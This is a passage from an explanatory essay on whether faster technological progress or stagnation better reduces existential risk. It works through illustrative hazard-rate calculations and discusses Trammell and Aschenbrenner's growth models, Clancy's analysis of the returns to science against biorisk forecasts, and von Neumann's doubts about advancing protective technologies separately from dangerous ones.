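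Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough. The cumulative risk is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−cumulative risk). If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the cumulative risk is about 0.14, and humanity has an 87 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But if the rate halved only each time the number of years elapsed doubled, the cumulative risk would grow without limit, and a catastrophe would again be certain.

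Halting technological progress avoids the one-off transition risks of new technologies but leaves the state risks people already live with, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals. Synthetic biology carries both kinds of risk, because an experiment can go wrong the first time someone tries it, and afterwards other people know how to repeat it.

### An illustrative crossover

Suppose a stagnant humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. If it develops a new technology instead, it runs a one-off risk of 20 per cent. If it survives that, its hazard rate falls to 0.001 per cent a year, perhaps because the technology provides defences against older dangers. These numbers are illustrative. The chances of surviving for T years are:

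> Stagnation: e^(−0.001T)
>
> Progress: 0.8 × e^(−0.00001T)

| Years from now | Chance of survival with stagnation | Chance of survival with progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 225 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 72% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 29% |

If technology stops at a dangerous level, humanity is more likely to survive the next two centuries under stagnation, but progress is safer beyond about 225 years. Someone who values only survival would refuse any added risk of extinction if stagnation were perfectly safe, but when it is dangerous she should usually accept a one-in-five risk in order to progress. Humanity can expect to survive 1,000 years under stagnation and 80,000 under progress, so if she values every year equally, she should accept a transition risk of up to 99 per cent. She should also choose progress if her only goal is for humanity to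 last another 10,000 years.

People who care only about those now alive have a much shorter horizon. Over 40 years, the risk of catastrophe is about 4 per cent with stagnation and 20 per cent with progress. They would need some other reason to gamble on progress, such as the very long lives in Bostrom's model.

A pause is also riskier when the present is dangerous. Waiting for a century at an annual hazard rate of 0.1 per cent carries a risk of nearly 10 per cent, so it improves the chance of long-term survival only if it cuts the transition risk from 20 per cent to below about 11.6 per cent.

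These results depend on the hazard rate falling after the transition. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent, progress would be more dangerous than stagnation over any period, because the transition would add a new risk without removing an old one. The case for progress therefore depends on having a reason to expect that new technology will make the world safer.

### Passing through danger faster and buying safety

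In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out in detail the two reasons the Substack reply to Ord gave for thinking that faster progress might lower the risk. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so the risk at each level is roughly the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. A century at a level with an annual hazard rate of 0.1 per cent carries a risk of almost 10 per cent. Moving through that level twice as fast would cut the risk to about 5 per cent.

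Faster progress may bring a more dangerous level of technology sooner, so the hazard rate may rise. In this model, people would be wrong to conclude from such a rise that speed is making them less safe, because they would have had to pass through the dangerous level anyway. Ord's argument about advancing progress concerned how much value people enjoy before humanity ends, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens.

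In one thought experiment, a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

This first argument gives no reason to think that the hazard rate will ever fall. If it never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that. According to the second argument, the rate would fall because richer people gain less from extra consumption and so are willing to give up more of it for safety.

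Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with a planner who chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous ways of making things. The hazard rate is:

> Hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so people can always reduce the hazard rate by keeping their consumption fixed and devoting all further growth to safety.

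At first the planner sets x to 1, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Later the planner lowers x, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Some think pollution follows one, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once people can afford to clean up. The hazard rate can follow this path even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

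The hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy, because a society that stagnated at a low level of technology might have had a very low hazard rate.

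In the main simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The hazard rate today is about 0.1 per cent, a figure taken from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises this by only 0.7 percentage points.

Risk also rises at first on the simulated path. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that stopping today would be safer for the first two or three centuries, much as in the illustrative example.

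The planner makes enormous sacrifices to achieve this. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2 per cent a year but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent, so after two centuries people would be consuming less than a tenth of what they could. By contrast, in 2020 the world was spending around $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about a millionth of world output, according to an estimate by Ord that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. They think this figure is far below the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also reduces smaller dangers. Even so, governments would have to change their behaviour greatly to follow the planner's path.

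### When faster progress raises the risk

Acceleration can be harmful if safety does not keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with the calendar, however fast technology advances:

> Hazard rate = A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)²

If technology grows slowly, with A equal to (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it grows faster, with A equal to (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk has no limit and a catastrophe is certain. In this example, faster growth leads people to dangerous technology before their defences are ready.

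Something similar happens if nobody can spend money on safety. Growiec and Prettner consider a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version of their model, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when the economy grows at a constant percentage rate, the hazard rate rises by the same amount each year, and by a larger amount if growth is faster.

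Greater wealth may also fail to make countries safer when they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union both became richer in the 1950s and 1960s, and each built thousands of nuclear warheads. Each had a reason to arm because the other did, and getting richer did not remove that reason.

If each experiment is equally dangerous whether people run it alone or alongside others, speed doesn't affect the cumulative transition risk, because they run the same experiments either way. Faster progress raises the risk if simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, perhaps because laboratories have less time to learn from one another's accidents, and lowers it if simultaneous experiments are safer.

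A good policy response can make acceleration safer. Monitoring wastewater, for example, can detect an outbreak from any of several experiments, so the same spending provides more protection when the experiments run at the same time. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates this benefit, because every laboratory needs some protection of its own, such as safety equipment. They also point out that complete stagnation is the safest path if all risk comes from developing new technology, which is what the stylised choice between risky progress and safe stagnation assumes.

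### From Aschenbrenner's first version to the latest

The argument began with *Existential Risk and Growth*, a preliminary paper Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote at Columbia University. In its model, society divides its research between consumption and safety, and the hazard rate depends on how much of each the economy produces. Faster growth in the model raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In the abstract of the next version, Aschenbrenner (2020) warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

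Critics focused on the equation for the hazard rate. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls it a vast simplification with little empirical evidence. A commenter on another forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, says the main conclusions probably come from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

The 2024 version has a simpler economy in which technology grows at a given rate and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up. It also analyses transition risk separately. These changes make the argument clearer but don't fully answer the critics, because assuming that β is larger than α still guarantees that a rich enough society can make itself safe by giving up consumption.

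In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces the risk. People have to trade consumption against safety only above it.

A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage explaining why the safest rate of growth might still be limited. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, very fast growth adds more transition risk than it removes state risk. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest rate is above zero. 2PM concludes that people should express caution by steering rather than braking. That does not follow. The result is an argument against stopping forever, but a society already growing faster than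 the safest rate could reduce its risk by slowing down.

### Clancy's test of faster science

Even if faster science increased the risk of catastrophe, its benefits might be worth the danger. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates how much science has raised incomes and improved health, converts these gains into welfare, and compares them with forecasts of the harm science might do.

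He concentrates on synthetic biology and the fear that terrorists will design viruses deadlier than any in nature. In his main scenario, science at some point makes this possible and the annual danger jumps. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils". Faster science brings both the benefits and the start of this period sooner.

For the size of the danger, Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on the risks in question. They made forecasts, debated them in groups and revised them. They were asked, among other things, how likely it was that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were:

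| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The experts' median rises by about a third of a percentage point a year between 2030 and 2050, and by only about a twentieth of a point a year after that. This fits a danger that rises and then falls, although subtracting one median from another is a crude way to estimate annual risk. The superforecasters' median rises at nearly the same rate in both periods.

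Clancy first leaves out the possibility that civilisation ends. The benefits of science then outweigh the harm as long as new dangers raise annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or 12 million extra deaths a year in a population of eight billion. He argues that the best forecasts of the increase are substantially lower, so even severe pandemics would not make faster science undesirable.

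The possibility of extinction makes the result much less certain. The experts' estimate of the annual extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, people should not speed up science if they think the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth far more, at least 14,000 years as simple scaling suggests. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

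The ways of valuing the future discussed earlier fall on both sides of the experts' threshold of 100 years. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so someone who counts only them could favour faster science even on the experts' forecasts, unless they expected those people to live much longer. A total utilitarian who expects humanity to last a billion years would be far above both thresholds, as would many people who value humanity's survival for its own sake.

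But those people should not automatically want science to slow down, because they also have the most to gain if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that progress leads to safety. Clancy takes this possibility seriously. If later science could end the dangerous period, it might be better to get through that period quickly.

He also gives an example of how faster research could increase risk if safety improves with time rather than with that research. AI developers might discover defences against engineered viruses largely independently of academic biology. If faster academic research made the viruses possible several years earlier without bringing the defences forward, people would spend longer unprotected.

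### If the present danger is small

Stagnation looks dangerous in these examples mainly because they assume a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which is little more than a guess. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern exaggerated the risk by at least a factor of ten. If the rate is 0.01 per cent, the crossover in the illustrative example comes after almost 2,500 years instead of 225, and at 0.001 per cent progress never catches up with stagnation.

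If stopping somehow removed all human-made danger, stagnation could be safer still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. An advanced society that had survived the transition in the example would still face a hazard rate more than eight times that.

Whether stopping is safer also depends on how high the risk ahead will rise. In the discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter suggests that humanity may be at the foot of a mountain of risk, with a dangerous climb between it and safety on the other side. If the peak is high enough, it might be better not to climb. Suppose stagnation carries a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction a year and the new technology has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 37 per cent if it stops and 9 per cent if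 it continues.

This is a good reply for anyone who would be satisfied with 10,000 years. It does not show that stagnation is safe forever, since any constant hazard rate is eventually fatal. But the hazard rate may not stay constant in a society that stops inventing things. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the danger stays the same if technology does, yet governments could dismantle warheads, agree on inspections and secure dangerous laboratories with tools they already have. If such measures halved the hazard rate every century, humanity would have an 87 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely, as calculated earlier.

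Stagnation could also become more dangerous. More countries could acquire nuclear weapons without inventing anything new, and existing methods of altering viruses could spread to more people. It is hard to predict whether political progress would outpace these dangers, but ending invention would not by itself keep the risk constant.

### Developing protective technologies first

People may be able to advance some technologies while holding back others. For example, they could develop vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer dangerous viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this could well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

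In the crossover example, suppose people postpone the dangerous technology for 50 years and work on protection. This halves the hazard rate to 0.05 per cent a year during the wait and lowers the transition risk from 20 to 10 per cent. Their chance of surviving the wait and the transition is about 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they go ahead at once. Someone who values progress can also accept this plan more easily than a complete halt, because most of science continues and the dangerous technology is only delayed.

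The plan requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and to advance them separately. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that this was possible in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes at length. He thought that useful and harmful technologies, and the sciences behind them, were too intertwined for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", so in the long run people could suppress the harmful ones only by ending all technological progress.

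His evidence was the attempt to keep military science secret from other research. He thought such secrecy worked for perhaps five years, and that any division of technology into useful and harmful parts would break down within ten. He also thought that banning technology went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and found it hard to imagine anyone doing it successfully.

If he was right, a ban on one dangerous technology could last only if people gave up nearly all further progress, which brings back the original choice between progress and stagnation. His doubts about bans would apply even more strongly to a ban on all progress.

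Clancy answers that a few years of separation might be enough. If AI could soon transform society, delaying dangerous biology by several years could be very valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought such a delay was feasible. Clancy adds that he is proposing only to put effort into goals other than accelerating science, not to slow it down.

Delaying a dangerous technology makes sense if protection against it will be ready in time. A five-year delay in a method for making viruses could save many lives if a vaccine or a detection system arrives in the fourth year. If the protection takes 20 years, the same delay mostly postpones the danger.

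Some useful technologies are also easier to separate from dangerous ones than von Neumann's argument suggests. Health officials can monitor wastewater for signs of an outbreak without learning how to cause one. Vaccine research is harder to separate because its findings could help someone make a worse virus.
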